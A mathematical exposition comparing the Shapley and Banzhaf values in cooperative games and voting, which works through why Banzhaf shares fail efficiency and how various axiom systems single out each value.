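With three players, each single player's worth has weight −1/4 in the sum of the Banzhaf shares, each pair's worth has weight 1/4, and the grand coalition's worth has weight 3/4. In the example, the pairs are worth 60, 30 and 0 and the grand coalition is worth 120, so the Banzhaf shares add up to 90/4 + 120 × 3/4 = 22.5 + 90 = 112.5.

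The Banzhaf total thus depends on what coalitions smaller than the full group can earn. It rises with the earnings of those that have more than half the players and falls with the earnings of those that have fewer than half. If A and B could earn 100 as a pair instead of 60, the Banzhaf total would rise by 10 to 122.5, although the three players would still have only 120 to share.

The harvest of the landlord and his ten peasants is worth 110, but their Banzhaf values can add up to much less or much more. If the harvest needs at least eight peasants, the landlord's Banzhaf value is about 6 and each peasant's is about 3.9, for a total of about 45. If three peasants are enough, each peasant's value is still about 3.9, but the landlord's rises to about 104, for a total of about 143. The Shapley shares add up to 110 in both cases, with each peasant receiving 8 in the first and 3 in the second.

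Martino (2020), in *Probabilistic values for simplicial complexes*, calls an assessment pessimistic when the shares add up to less than v(N) and optimistic when they add up to more. In this sense, the Banzhaf value is pessimistic for the harvest that needs eight peasants and optimistic for the one that needs three.

### How much of each dividend the shares pay out

Dividends show which games cause the error. Each of the t members of a coalition T receives d(T)/t under the Shapley value, so together they receive the whole dividend. Under the Banzhaf value each receives d(T)/2ᵗ⁻¹, so the sum of all the shares is

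sum of d(T) × t/2ᵗ⁻¹ over all nonempty T.

| Members of T | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the dividend paid out, Shapley | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fraction of the dividend paid out, Banzhaf | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5/16 | 5/256 |

On the highway, the Banzhaf shares include all the tolls from trips over two segments (60 + 30), but only three quarters of the 30 from trips along the whole road. The missing quarter is 7.5, so the shares add up to 112.5 instead of the total of 120.

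The Banzhaf shares therefore add up exactly in every two-player game. They also add up in every additive game, where each coalition earns the sum of what its members would earn alone, because only single players have dividends there. In other games the total can be right by coincidence. For example, the shares of a three-player dividend of 20 add up to 15, which is 5 too low, and the shares of a four-player dividend of −10 add up to −5, which is 5 too high, so the two errors cancel.

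Kępczyński and Skibski call a game positive when it has no negative dividends. In a positive game, the Banzhaf total cannot exceed v(N), because the players together receive at most the full amount of each dividend. The total also cannot fall below n/2ⁿ⁻¹ of v(N), the fraction they receive of the grand coalition's dividend. With three players, the total is therefore between 75% and 100% of v(N), and in the running example it is 93.75%.

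The Banzhaf total can exceed v(N) when some dividends are negative. In any three-player game, only the grand coalition's dividend makes the total differ from v(N), and the total is v(N) − d(N)/4. If three voters must all agree, d(N) is 1 and the total is 3/4. If they decide by majority, d(N) is −2 and the total is 3/2.

The missing total also accounts for much of the distance between the two values. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* measures this distance by squaring the differences between the players' shares and adding the squares over all unanimity games. Suppose the Banzhaf shares in a unanimity game on t of the n players fall short of 1 by e. Each of the t members then gets e/t less than their Shapley share, and the squares add up to e²/t. Adding e/n to every player's share would make up the shortfall and reduce that sum by e²/n, which is a fraction t/n of it. In a large game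 most coalitions contain about half the players, so this removes about half the squared distance, and the other half comes from how the two values divide the total.

### How far the total can be off in a vote

In a vote, the Banzhaf shares add up to the average number of voters who could have reversed the result by changing their vote, if everyone votes by tossing a coin. When three voters decide by majority, they split two to one in six of the eight possible combinations of votes, and either member of the majority could have reversed the result. Nobody could in the two unanimous combinations. The average is (6 × 2)/8 = 3/2. If a motion needs all three votes, all three voters could have reversed the result when it passes, and the lone opponent could have in each of the three combinations where it fails by one vote. The average is then (3 + 3)/8 = 3/4.

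By contrast, every order of arrival has exactly one pivotal voter, so the Shapley–Shubik indices always add up to 1.

As the number of voters, n, grows, the Banzhaf total under unanimity is n/2ⁿ⁻¹, which quickly approaches 0, while the total under majority rule increases. Under majority rule with an odd number of voters, a voter has a swing when the others split evenly. By Stirling's approximation for factorials, the probability of an even split is about √(2/(πn)) for large n, so the total for all n voters is about √(2n/π).

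| Voters | Banzhaf total, unanimity | Banzhaf total, majority | √(2n/π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 1.88 | 1.78 |
| 11 | 0.01 | 2.71 | 2.65 |
| 101 | practically 0 | 8.04 | 8.02 |

These two rules give the extreme totals. The multiplier (2s − n)/2ⁿ⁻¹ is positive for coalitions with more than half the voters and negative for those with fewer than half, so majority rule, under which exactly the larger coalitions win, gives the largest total. In Napel's example, five voters hold 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, and their Banzhaf indices add up to 25/16, or about 1.56, compared with 1.88 when five voters have equal votes.

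Counting orders of arrival gives the lower limit on the Banzhaf total. As long as the grand coalition wins, each of the n! orders contains one pivotal voter. A swing in which a voter joins a coalition of s others accounts for s!(n − s − 1)! of these orders. This is never more than (n − 1)!, so a voting rule must have at least n swings. Each swing adds 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ to the Banzhaf total, so the total is at least n/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is the total when the rule requires unanimity.

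Owen's multilinear extension explains why the totals differ. In the running example, if every player joins with the same probability p, the coalition's expected worth is 90p² + 30p³. As p rises, this expected worth grows at a rate of 180p + 90p², which is the sum of the three players' expected contributions. The Shapley total is the average of this rate as p goes from 0 to 1, which equals the whole rise in expected worth, from 0 to v(N) = 120. The Banzhaf total is the rate at p = 1/2, which is 90 + 22.5 = 112.5.

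In a vote, the same curve shows the motion's chance of passing, which rises from 0 to 1 as support grows. With 101 voters and majority rule, almost all of the rise happens near p = 1/2, where the slope is about 8. Under unanimity, the rise happens near p = 1, and the curve is almost flat at p = 1/2.

### Which weights make the shares add up

The multipliers also show which other weights would work. Suppose a value's weights depend only on coalition size. If its shares are to add up to v(N) in every game, the multiplier of v(S) must be 0 for every smaller coalition, since otherwise changing the worth of S alone would change the total. The multiplier of v(N) must be 1. This gives the conditions

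s × w(s − 1) = (n − s) × w(s) for every s from 1 to n − 1, and n × w(n − 1) = 1.

These conditions determine every weight. With three players, the last condition gives w(2) = 1/3. Taking s = 2 gives 2 × w(1) = w(2), so w(1) = 1/6, and taking s = 1 gives w(0) = 2 × w(1) = 1/3. These are the Shapley weights, and the same calculation produces them for any n.

This condition means that every coalition size must carry the same total weight. A player can join (n − s)/s times as many coalitions of size s as of size s − 1. The condition sets the weight of each coalition of size s to the weight of one of size s − 1 divided by that same factor, so the two sizes carry equal total weight. The Banzhaf value fails this condition once there are three or more players, because it gives more total weight to the middle sizes.

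Many other values are efficient if the weights may differ between players. *Efficiency Axioms for simplicial complexes* (2020) gives the condition for this wider class, including games in which some coalitions cannot form. When every coalition can form, the condition requires that, for each nonempty coalition smaller than N, the weights on its members' contributions when they join last have the same sum as the weights on outsiders' contributions when they join it.

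For example, if A always arrives first, B second and C third, the payments are 0, 60 and 60, which add up to 120. Any other probabilities for the six orders also produce an efficient value, because each order pays out 120. *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (2024) notes that these random-order values are efficient, that semivalues treat players symmetrically, and that the Shapley value has both properties.

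### The theorem on semivalues

Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, asked what remains if one drops efficiency from the axioms for the Shapley value. They called the remaining rules semivalues and defined them by four conditions:

- The value is linear. When games are added together or multiplied by a number, the shares are too.
- The value is symmetric. Relabelling the players relabels the shares in the same way.
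- If adding members never lowers a coalition's worth, no player gets a negative share.
- In an additive game, each player gets his or her stand-alone worth.

For a fixed set of players, these conditions allow any weights that depend only on coalition size, are never negative and add up to 1 over all the coalitions a player could join. But Dubey and his co-authors wanted one rule for games of every size, so adding a null player must not change anyone else's share. Kępczyński and Skibski show that without this requirement, a rule could use the Shapley value when the number of players is odd and the Banzhaf value when it is even. Three players in a unanimity game would then receive 1/3 each, but adding a null player would reduce their shares to 1/8 × 2 = 1/4 each.

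To prevent this, the weights for n players must follow from those for n + 1. If the extra player is null, a player contributes the same amount by joining S as by joining S with the null player, so the weights for these two cases must add up to the old weight of S. For example, the Shapley weight for joining nobody in a two-player game is 1/2. Adding a null player splits it into 1/3 for joining nobody and 1/6 for joining the null player alone. The Banzhaf weight is also 1/2, and it splits into 1/4 and 1/4.

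Dubey and colleagues proved that every semivalue comes from a probability distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1. A player's share is their expected marginal contribution when a number p is drawn from the distribution and each of the other players joins independently with probability p. The weight for joining a particular coalition of s players is the average of pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹ over the distribution. Each distribution gives a different semivalue.

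One of their two proofs uses a theorem by the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti. The proof involves an endless supply of other players, each of whom has or has not joined when a given player arrives. By symmetry, the probability of any pattern depends only on how many have joined. De Finetti's theorem implies that such a sequence behaves like tosses of a single coin whose bias was drawn at random beforehand, and the distribution of that bias is the one in the theorem being proved.

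In the running example, several familiar rules turn out to be semivalues:

| Distribution of p | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 (stand-alone worth) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1/2 (Banzhaf) | 52.5 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 112.5 |
| Always 1 (last contribution) | 120 | 90 | 60 | 270 |
| 0 or 1 with equal probability | 60 | 45 | 30 | 135 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 (Shapley) | 55 | 40 | 25 | 120 |

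Dubey and colleagues state that the Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue. Unanimity games give a short proof. In the unanimity game on t players, each player adds 1 only when all the others have joined, so the shares add up to t times the average of pᵗ⁻¹. For this to equal 1 for every t, the average of p must be 1/2, the average of p² must be 1/3, the average of p³ must be 1/4, and so on. The uniform distribution on [0, 1] is the only distribution on that interval with all these averages.

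This also explains why the Banzhaf shares first fail with three players. Their distribution of p has the correct average, 1/2, which is enough for two-player games. But p is always 1/2, so the average of p² is 1/4 and the total for three-player unanimity is 3/4. The rule that draws 0 or 1 has the same average but varies too much, so its average of p² is 1/2 and the total is 3/2.

In small games, a mixture of these rules can get the total right. Simpson's rule, a standard method for estimating the average of a curve, gives weights of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6 to its values at the start, midpoint and end of an interval. Applied to a player's expected contribution, it gives

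(stand-alone worth + 4 × Banzhaf value + last contribution)/6.

For A, this is (0 + 210 + 120)/6 = 55, which is the Shapley value. The mixture equals the Shapley value in every game with up to four players, because Simpson's rule is exact for curves with no power of p higher than the third. With five players they can differ. In the five-player unanimity game, the mixture's shares add up to 25/24 instead of 1.

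### Can every player expect to join in the middle?

Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, traced the Banzhaf total to players' beliefs about how coalitions form. He treated a value's weights as a player's beliefs. In his account, a coalition grows one member at a time and at some point invites the player to join. Each coalition's weight is the probability the player assigns to being invited by that coalition.

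We can picture these beliefs as positions on a line from 0 to 1, with the players joining from left to right. Under the Shapley value, each player thinks that all the players, themselves included, are equally likely to be anywhere on the line. Under the Banzhaf value, each player thinks this of the others but places themselves exactly at the midpoint.

The players cannot all be right about their chances of arriving at a given position. With 11 players, each believes they have a 24.6% chance of arriving sixth. Exactly one player arrives sixth in any order, so the eleven chances should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.7. Their chances of arriving last add up to only 0.01. Because the sixth arrival decides a majority vote and the eleventh decides a unanimous one, the Banzhaf total for 11 voters is 2.7 under majority rule and 0.01 under unanimity.

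Weber proved that the Shapley value is the only semivalue whose shares add up to 1 in every simple game in which some coalition wins. He concluded that it is the only one that comes from consistent expectations. His proof uses the places where a distribution differs from the uniform one. If players think they are especially likely to join near some point on the line, their shares will total more than 1 in a large group's vote with a threshold near that point. For the Banzhaf value, that point is 1/2 and the vote is majority rule.

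Weber's criticism depends on reading the shares as expectations about one process in which players join in turn. The coin-toss model avoids this problem because more than one voter may be able to reverse the same result. In a two-to-one vote, for example, either member of the majority could do so by switching sides. The total of 3/2 is the average number of such voters, so it need not be 1. But if the shares are the payments that players expect from a fixed sum, their expectations do conflict.

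The conflict can be extreme when there are many small players. Suppose one shareholder has 200 votes, 800 others have one vote each, and a motion needs 501 votes to pass. The large shareholder almost always decides the result, because about 400 of the small shareholders will be in favour. Its Banzhaf index is almost 1, and the indices of the small shareholders add up to almost 0.

If the motion needs 600 votes instead, the result is close whenever the large shareholder is in favour, because the motion then passes only if at least 400 of the 800 others agree. The large shareholder's Banzhaf index falls to 0.51. Each small shareholder's index is only 0.014, but these add up to 11.3. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, the large shareholder has about 1/4 and the small ones together about 3/4 in both cases.

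Weber showed that this happens generally when a fixed number of votes is divided among more and more small players. If some group of large players needs exactly half of those votes to meet the quota, each small player's Banzhaf index shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of small players, so their combined index grows without limit. If no group of large players needs exactly half, the small players' individual indices shrink exponentially and their sum approaches 0.

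Weber objected to the common practice of rescaling the Banzhaf shares, which requires dividing them by their sum. He compared adding up such shares to adding "apples and oranges", since each one rests on a different player's beliefs. In a later chapter, *Probabilistic values for games* (1988), he calls efficiency (the requirement that shares add up to the total) natural when a value is used to distribute wealth fairly, but sees no reason to expect it when individual players assess their own prospects.

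Radzik and Driessen (2002), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Probablistic Efficient Values for Cooperative Games*, replace the usual efficiency condition with a requirement that the shares add up to the total of the gains the players subjectively expect. With Banzhaf beliefs, A, B and C would then have 112.5 to allocate, although they still earn 120.

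## Which axioms single out the Shapley value?

The theorem of Dubey, Neyman and Weber picks the Shapley value out of the semivalues, which all average marginal contributions. Shapley's own theorem of 1953 assumes no averaging. It considers every rule that assigns a number to each player, and proves that only one of them meets a short list of requirements, or axioms. Wiese (2010), in *Applied cooperative game theory*, lists four:

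- Efficiency. The shares add up to v(N).
- Symmetry. If two players add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, they receive equal shares.
- Null player. A player who adds nothing to any coalition receives 0.
- Additivity. If we add two games together, coalition by coalition, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of his or her shares in the two games.

Shapley stated his theorem with three axioms, because one of them combines efficiency with the condition that a null player gets nothing. Sobolev's *Shapley value* gives the original wording. A set T of players is a carrier of the game if, for every coalition S, v(S) equals the worth of the members of S who belong to T. The axiom requires the shares of a carrier's members to add up to v(T). The grand coalition is always a carrier, so the shares of all the players must add up to v(N), which is efficiency.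 If C is a null player, A and B are also a carrier, and their shares must add up to the same total, so C gets nothing.

### The uniqueness proof

The proof first derives the shares in a unanimity game on a set T of t players, multiplied by a number d. It then builds every other game out of such games.

1. Players outside T add nothing to any coalition, so the null player axiom gives them 0.
2. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares.
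3. The grand coalition is worth d, so by efficiency each member of T receives d/t.
4. Every game is a sum of such games, one for each dividend. By additivity, a player's share is the sum of d(T)/t over all the coalitions T that the player belongs to.

In the running example, the axioms therefore leave no choice but to give A 55, B 40 and C 25.

So far, the argument proves only that at most one rule satisfies the axioms. There would be no such rule if the axioms contradicted each other. The average over random orders of arrival shows that they are consistent, because it satisfies all four. It is efficient because the payments in each order telescope, and the other three properties follow directly from the formula.

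None of the four axioms is redundant. If we drop any one of them, some other rule satisfies the remaining three:

| Axiom dropped | Another rule that satisfies the rest | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Banzhaf value | 52.5 | 37.5 | 22.5 |
| Null player | Equal division | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Symmetry | Marginal contributions in the fixed order A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Additivity | Equal division among the players who are not null | 40 | 40 | 40 |

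The rule in the last row fails additivity because dividing the highway's three sources of income separately gives different totals from dividing them together. If the operators divided each source separately, C would get nothing from trips over only B and A, and the totals would be 55, 40 and 25. When they divide the combined income, nobody is null, so each gets 40.

### Where the proof fails for the Banzhaf value

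The Banzhaf value is a plain average of marginal contributions, so it satisfies symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity. The proof therefore applies to it up to the step that uses efficiency. In the unanimity game on T, multiplied by d, players outside T get 0 and members get equal shares, but without efficiency those shares need not add up to d. The Banzhaf value gives each member d/2ᵗ⁻¹.

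Without efficiency, many other rules are possible. Let each member of a coalition of t players receive c(t) times its dividend, where c(1), c(2), …, c(n) are any n numbers. Every choice of these numbers produces a symmetric, additive rule that gives null players nothing. The Shapley value sets c(t) = 1/t and the Banzhaf value sets c(t) = 1/2ᵗ⁻¹. Efficiency fixes all n numbers, because t × c(t) must equal 1 for every t. Requiring that dummy players receive their stand-alone worth fixes only c(1).

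### Young's theorem: monotonicity instead of additivity

Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, showed that one condition, strong monotonicity, can replace both additivity and the null player axiom. Strong monotonicity requires that if each of a player's marginal contributions is at least as large in one game as in another with the same players, the player's share must be at least as large too.

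A weaker condition, due to Nimrod Megiddo, requires only that no player lose when the worth of the grand coalition rises and all other worths stay the same. Equal division meets this condition but not Young's strong monotonicity. A null player's contributions are always 0, so under strong monotonicity the player's share must be the same in every game where the player is null, but an equal share varies with the total.

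More generally, if a player makes the same contributions in two games, strong monotonicity applies in both directions, so the player's share must be the same in both. A player's share can therefore depend only on the player's own contributions. Young's proof uses only this property, symmetry and efficiency.

The proof is by induction on the number of nonzero dividends. If there are none, every coalition earns 0, so all the players are interchangeable and each gets 0. A null player in any other game makes the same contributions as in this all-zero game, so it also gets 0. If only one coalition has a nonzero dividend, its members split it equally, as in Shapley's proof.

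Now suppose the result holds for games with up to k nonzero dividends, and take a game with k + 1. If a player is missing from one of the k + 1 coalitions, deleting that coalition's dividend doesn't change any of the player's contributions. The player's share is therefore the same as in a game with k dividends, where we already know it is the Shapley value. The players who belong to all k + 1 coalitions are interchangeable, so they split equally whatever remains of v(N). The Shapley value also divides this remainder equally, so the two rules agree for these players too.

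In the running example, B is missing from AC, so we can find B's share after deleting the tolls from trips over A and C. That leaves 60 from AB and 30 from ABC. In this smaller game, C is missing from AB, so we can find C's share after deleting the 60 as well. That leaves only the 30 from ABC, and C gets 10 of it. A and B split the other 80 of the smaller game equally, so B's share is 40. In the same way, deleting AB instead of AC gives C a share of 25. A belongs to all three coalitions and gets the rest of the 120, which is 55.

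Young worked with superadditive games, in which two separate groups never earn less by joining together. His induction is slightly longer than this one because every game in it has to be superadditive.

The Banzhaf value is strongly monotonic too, since an average cannot fall when none of its terms falls. Efficiency is again the only axiom on the list that it violates. Without efficiency, the other axioms in Young's theorem do not imply additivity. For example, the rule that gives each player his or her largest marginal contribution is symmetric and strongly monotonic, but not additive. P's largest contribution is 1 in the three-voter majority game, and also 1 in the game where all three must agree. In the sum of the two games, P contributes 0 on joining nobody and 1 in every other case, so P's largest contribution is still 1, while additivity would require 2.

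### Balanced contributions and the potential

The game theorist Roger Myerson showed that efficiency and one other axiom, balanced contributions, are enough to single out the Shapley value. Balanced contributions requires that, for every pair of players A and B, A's share falls by the same amount when B leaves the game as B's share does when A leaves.

Wiese illustrates this with a market for gloves in which one person has a left glove and four others each have a right glove. A pair is worth 1, and a glove without a match is worth nothing. The Shapley value is 4/5 for the owner of the left glove and 1/20 for each of the others. If one of the four leaves, the left glove's owner drops to 3/4, a loss of 1/20. Each of the four would also lose 1/20 if the left glove's owner left, because the remaining gloves can't form a pair.

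When A or B leaves, the other loses its share of the dividend of every coalition that contains both. The Shapley value splits each coalition's dividend equally among its members, so the two losses are equal. In the running example, these coalitions are AB and ABC, and each player loses 30 + 10 = 40 if the other leaves.

The Banzhaf value also balances contributions, because it gives the members of a coalition equal parts of its dividend. A and B each lose 30 + 7.5 = 37.5 if the other leaves. In the glove market, the Banzhaf value is 15/16 for the left glove's owner and 1/16 for each of the others. The left glove's owner loses 1/16 if one of the others leaves, and each of the others loses 1/16 if the left glove's owner leaves.

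Balanced contributions fix the differences between players' shares once we know the shares in smaller games. If C leaves, A and B have 30 each under both values. If B leaves, A and C have 15 each, and if A leaves, B and C have nothing. The condition therefore gives

A's share − 15 = B's share − 0, and A's share − 30 = C's share − 0.

So A must receive 15 more than B and 30 more than C. If the shares add up to 120, they are 55, 40 and 25, the Shapley value. If they add up to 112.5, they are 52.5, 37.5 and 22.5, the Banzhaf value. The two values differ in this game only because their totals differ, and the balanced contributions condition does not determine the total.

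A related result in *Potential, Value, and Consistency* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1989) singles out the Shapley value without comparing players. It uses a function P that assigns a number to each game, and each player receives the amount by which P falls when that player leaves. These payments must add up to the worth of the grand coalition in every game, and P must be 0 when there are no players. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that exactly one such function exists, which they called the potential, and that the resulting payments are the Shapley value.

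The requirement determines P step by step from smaller games. With n players, the payments add up to n times P for the whole game, minus the sum of P over the n games in which one player is missing. Setting this equal to v(N) gives

P(N) = [v(N) + sum of P(N without i) over all players i]/n.

In the running example, P is 0 without A, 15 without B and 30 without C. For the whole game, P is (120 + 0 + 15 + 30)/3 = 55. Removing A lowers P by 55, removing B lowers it by 40 and removing C lowers it by 25.

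In terms of dividends, the potential is the sum of d(T)/t over all coalitions, here 30 + 15 + 10. When a player leaves, the sum loses the terms for every coalition containing that player, and those terms add up to the player's Shapley share. Summing d(T)/2ᵗ⁻¹ instead gives a function that yields the Banzhaf value in the same way. This function is 52.5 for the whole game, 15 without B and 30 without C. The Banzhaf value therefore also has a potential, but its payments do not add up to v(N).

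### What is a position in a game worth?

Shapley wanted a number for the prospect of having to play a game. Roth (1977), in *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility*, took this literally. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility assigns numbers to prospects so that a lottery is worth the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Roth treated positions in games as prospects, so someone could prefer B's place on the highway to C's, or to a fifty-fifty chance of A's place or nothing.

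Roth proved that the Shapley value is the utility of a person neutral to two kinds of risk. A person neutral to ordinary risk values a coin toss between two games the same as a single game in which every coalition earns the average of its worths in the two. Strategic risk is the uncertainty about what a player will get from the others, even when no lottery is involved. If r players must all agree before they can share one unit of money, a person neutral to strategic risk values being one of them the same as a 1/r chance of receiving the whole unit.

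A person whose utility is the Banzhaf value would judge the same position to be worth 1/2ʳ⁻¹. With three or more players, this is less than an equal share, so this person is averse to strategic risk.

Suppose ten heirs must all sign before a bank releases an estate of 5,120. Each heir's place has a Shapley value of 512 and a Banzhaf value of 10. If all the heirs valued their places at the Banzhaf value, an outsider could buy all ten for little more than 100 and collect the whole estate. But a single heir can consistently value a place at 10 if that heir thinks each of the others is as likely to refuse as to sign.

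Under this interpretation, efficiency need not be a rule of fair division, because it follows from neutrality to strategic risk. Whether people are neutral is an empirical question, and a person could be more optimistic than Roth's neutral player. In *The Nash Solution and the Utility of Bargaining*, Roth (1978) extended the analysis to bargaining in which players cannot transfer payoff to each other, and found that utility there also depends on the player's attitude to strategic risk.

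### Is additivity reasonable?

Additivity is the most disputed of Shapley's axioms. Efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom each concern a single game, while additivity relates a player's shares in different games. The main objection is that people may play two games differently when they play them together.

Suppose A owns a left glove, B and C each own a right glove, and a pair sells for 60. Because B and C compete to pair with A, A might keep almost all of the 60. In a separate venture, B and C can earn 60 together, which they split equally. Adding the results gives A about 60 and B and C about 30 each. But in the combined game, any two players can earn 60 and all three can earn 120. The players are therefore interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give them 40 each. The joint venture may well give B and C a reason to stop undercutting each other in the glove market.

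In the glove market, the Shapley value avoids the inconsistency by giving A only 40 and B and C 10 each. Given the other axioms, additivity therefore rules out any theory in which competition leaves B and C with nothing.

The objection is weaker when there is no bargaining to predict. If highway operators need a formula for dividing tolls, additivity means they get the same amounts whether they settle accounts every month or once a year. Without it, they would have reason to argue about the settlement schedule, which has nothing to do with the traffic. The axiom is also easier to defend in Roth's framework, where it is replaced by neutrality to ordinary risk. That assumption concerns how a person compares a lottery over games with the average of those games, not how people play two games at once.

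Young replied that we don't have to assume additivity, because it follows from symmetry, efficiency and strong monotonicity. He considered strong monotonicity much weaker than linearity and the dummy axiom combined. The objection can still be made, but now against strong monotonicity. Anyone who thinks A should get the full 60 for the glove must reject that condition and let a player's share depend on something other than the player's own contributions.

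Another part of the objection is that additivity seems to require a judgement about every pair of games, even unrelated ones. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, answered this by proving that to find the Shapley value of a game v, it is enough to apply the axioms to games built from v and its subgames by adding and subtracting. A subgame is the game that remains when some players can no longer contribute anything.

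These games include all the building blocks of Shapley's proof. In the running example, the subgame in which only A and B are active is 60 times the unanimity game on AB, and the one in which only A and C are active is 30 times the unanimity game on AC. Subtracting both from the whole game leaves 30 times the unanimity game on ABC. The same procedure isolates every dividend in any other game, so the rest of the proof works without comparisons to outside games. Neyman also proved a version that replaces additivity with a monotonicity condition like Young's.

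This makes additivity a more modest assumption, but it still treats the highway's income as three separate sums, even if B's bargaining position towards A depends on what A can earn with C.

### The transfer axiom for votes

Additivity also has a technical problem in voting, because a coalition that wins in two simple games is worth 2 in their sum, so the sum isn't a simple game. Pradeep Dubey solved this in 1975 with the transfer axiom. From any two voting rules, we can make one that passes a motion if either would, and another that passes it only if both would. The axiom requires each voter's total power under the two new rules to equal their total power under the two original ones.

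For example, one rule requires the consent of P and Q, and another requires the consent of P and R. The Shapley–Shubik index gives P 1/2 under each, for a total of 1. P's index is 2/3 if either pair is enough and 1/3 if all three must agree, which also adds up to 1. The Banzhaf index gives P 3/4 and 1/4 in these last two cases, again a total of 1. Both indices always satisfy the transfer axiom, so combining it with symmetry and the null player axiom still doesn't distinguish them.

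Abe (2026), in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, added the requirement that a voter's power be the same whether we count the coalitions that can pass a motion or those that can block one. It is then enough to assume the transfer axiom for voting rules under which nobody has a veto. The Banzhaf index also meets the added requirement. A voter who completes a blocking coalition by joining s others would complete a passing coalition by joining the remaining n − s − 1, and both values weight these two sizes equally. Of Abe's axioms, the Banzhaf index fails only efficiency.

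### Can a weaker axiom replace efficiency?

Efficiency separates the two values in all these theorems, so a defender of the Shapley value would like to derive it from something less direct. Einy and Haimanko (2011), in *Characterization of the Shapley–Shubik power index without the efficiency axiom*, gave a reason specific to voting for avoiding the efficiency axiom. Scaling every index to add up to 1 is harmless when comparing voters under the same rule, but it may distort comparisons of one voter's power under different rules.

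The gain-loss axiom can replace efficiency. It requires that whenever one voter's power increases from one voting rule to another, some other voter's power decreases, but it does not specify who loses or how much. Together with transfer, symmetry and the dummy axiom, it singles out the Shapley–Shubik index.

The important step compares the rules under which n equal voters need at least 1 vote, at least 2, and so on up to n. By symmetry, all voters have the same power under each rule. If that power were greater under one rule than under another, changing the rule could benefit everybody, which the axiom forbids. So a voter's power must be the same at every threshold. When the threshold is s + 1 votes, a voter has a swing only when joining exactly s others. Every coalition size must therefore carry the same total weight. Efficiency led to the same condition, which gives the Shapley weights.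 The dummy axiom then sets the scale by giving a dictator a power of 1.

When three voters move from unanimity to majority rule, every voter's Banzhaf index rises, which violates the gain-loss axiom. Felsenthal and Machover objected to the Shapley–Shubik index because it does not rise in this case, so anyone who accepts their objection will reject the axiom. The axiom therefore gives no independent reason to prefer the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of influence.

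Laruelle and Valenciano (2001), in *Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices revisited*, characterised both indices with lists that differ in a single axiom. Their axiom for the Shapley–Shubik index applies when a change of rules makes one minimal winning coalition (one that needs all its members to win) a losing one, and it requires the members to lose as much power in total as everyone else gains. In the three-voter majority game, if P and Q can no longer pass a motion without R, their Shapley–Shubik indices each fall from 1/3 to 1/6, and R's rises by the same total, from 1/3 to 2/3. Their Banzhaf indices each fall from 1/2 to 1/4, but R's rises only from 1/2 to 3/4. Einy and Haimanko point out that the requirement is close to efficiency, because it implies that the voters' total power is the same under every rule.

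For coalitional games in general, the gain-loss axiom can apply only to pairs of games with the same v(N), because everyone may gain when v(N) grows. Einy and Haimanko think that this restriction makes the axiom much less attractive as a substitute for efficiency. Casajus (2014), in *The Shapley value without efficiency and additivity*, nevertheless used the restricted version to remove both disputed axioms. Besides gain-loss and the dummy axiom, Casajus assumed only that the difference between two players' shares depends solely on the differences between their marginal contributions. Shan, Cui and Lyu (2023), in *Gain-Loss, Sign Differential Marginality and the Shapley Value*, later weakened this assumption.

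Casajus also gave a short proof of Einy and Haimanko's result for general games, which shows how gain-loss replaces efficiency. Suppose A, B and C earn 30 together in each of two games. In the first, they earn nothing unless all three cooperate. In the second, each earns 10 alone and cooperation adds nothing, so the dummy axiom gives each of them 10. By symmetry, they also receive equal shares in the first game. If those shares were more than 10, everyone would gain by moving from the second game to the first, and if they were less, everyone would lose. Gain-loss rules out both because the total is the same, so each share must be 10. The Banzhaf value gives each player 7.5 in the first game and 10 in the second, and gain-loss is the only one of Casajus's axioms that it violates.

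Haimanko (2025), in *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index*, tried to avoid any assumption about the total. If no voter has a veto and one voter chosen at random becomes inactive, each voter's Shapley–Shubik index in the original game equals their average index after the change. In the three-voter majority game, P's index becomes 0 if P is inactive and 1/2 if Q or R is, since the two remaining voters must then agree. The average is 1/3, which is P's Shapley–Shubik index in the original game. P's Banzhaf index takes the same values after the change, so its average is also 1/3, but in the original game it is 1/2.

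Haimanko proved that this property, together with transfer and the dummy axiom, singles out the Shapley–Shubik index without assuming efficiency or symmetry. The property needs to hold for only one suitable voting rule for each voter in each group of two or more. The weak point is the choice of what to average. If voters become inactive one after another, with each remaining voter equally likely to be next, they leave in random order. The axiom therefore brings back much of the random-order model that critics of the index reject.

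## Which axioms single out the Banzhaf value?

The Banzhaf value and many other rules satisfy the axioms in Shapley's theorem other than efficiency, so singling out the Banzhaf value requires a new axiom in place of efficiency. Dubey and Shapley supplied the first one in 1979, in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*. Like efficiency, their axiom fixes the sum of the shares, but at the total number of swings divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. Later writers call it the total power axiom.

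Only one step of Shapley's proof changes, the one where efficiency fixes the total in the unanimity game on T. Each of the t members has a swing in 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ coalitions, so the new axiom sets the total at t × 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ/2ⁿ⁻¹ = t/2ᵗ⁻¹. Each member therefore gets 1/2ᵗ⁻¹, the Banzhaf share, and the transfer axiom extends the result to every other vote.

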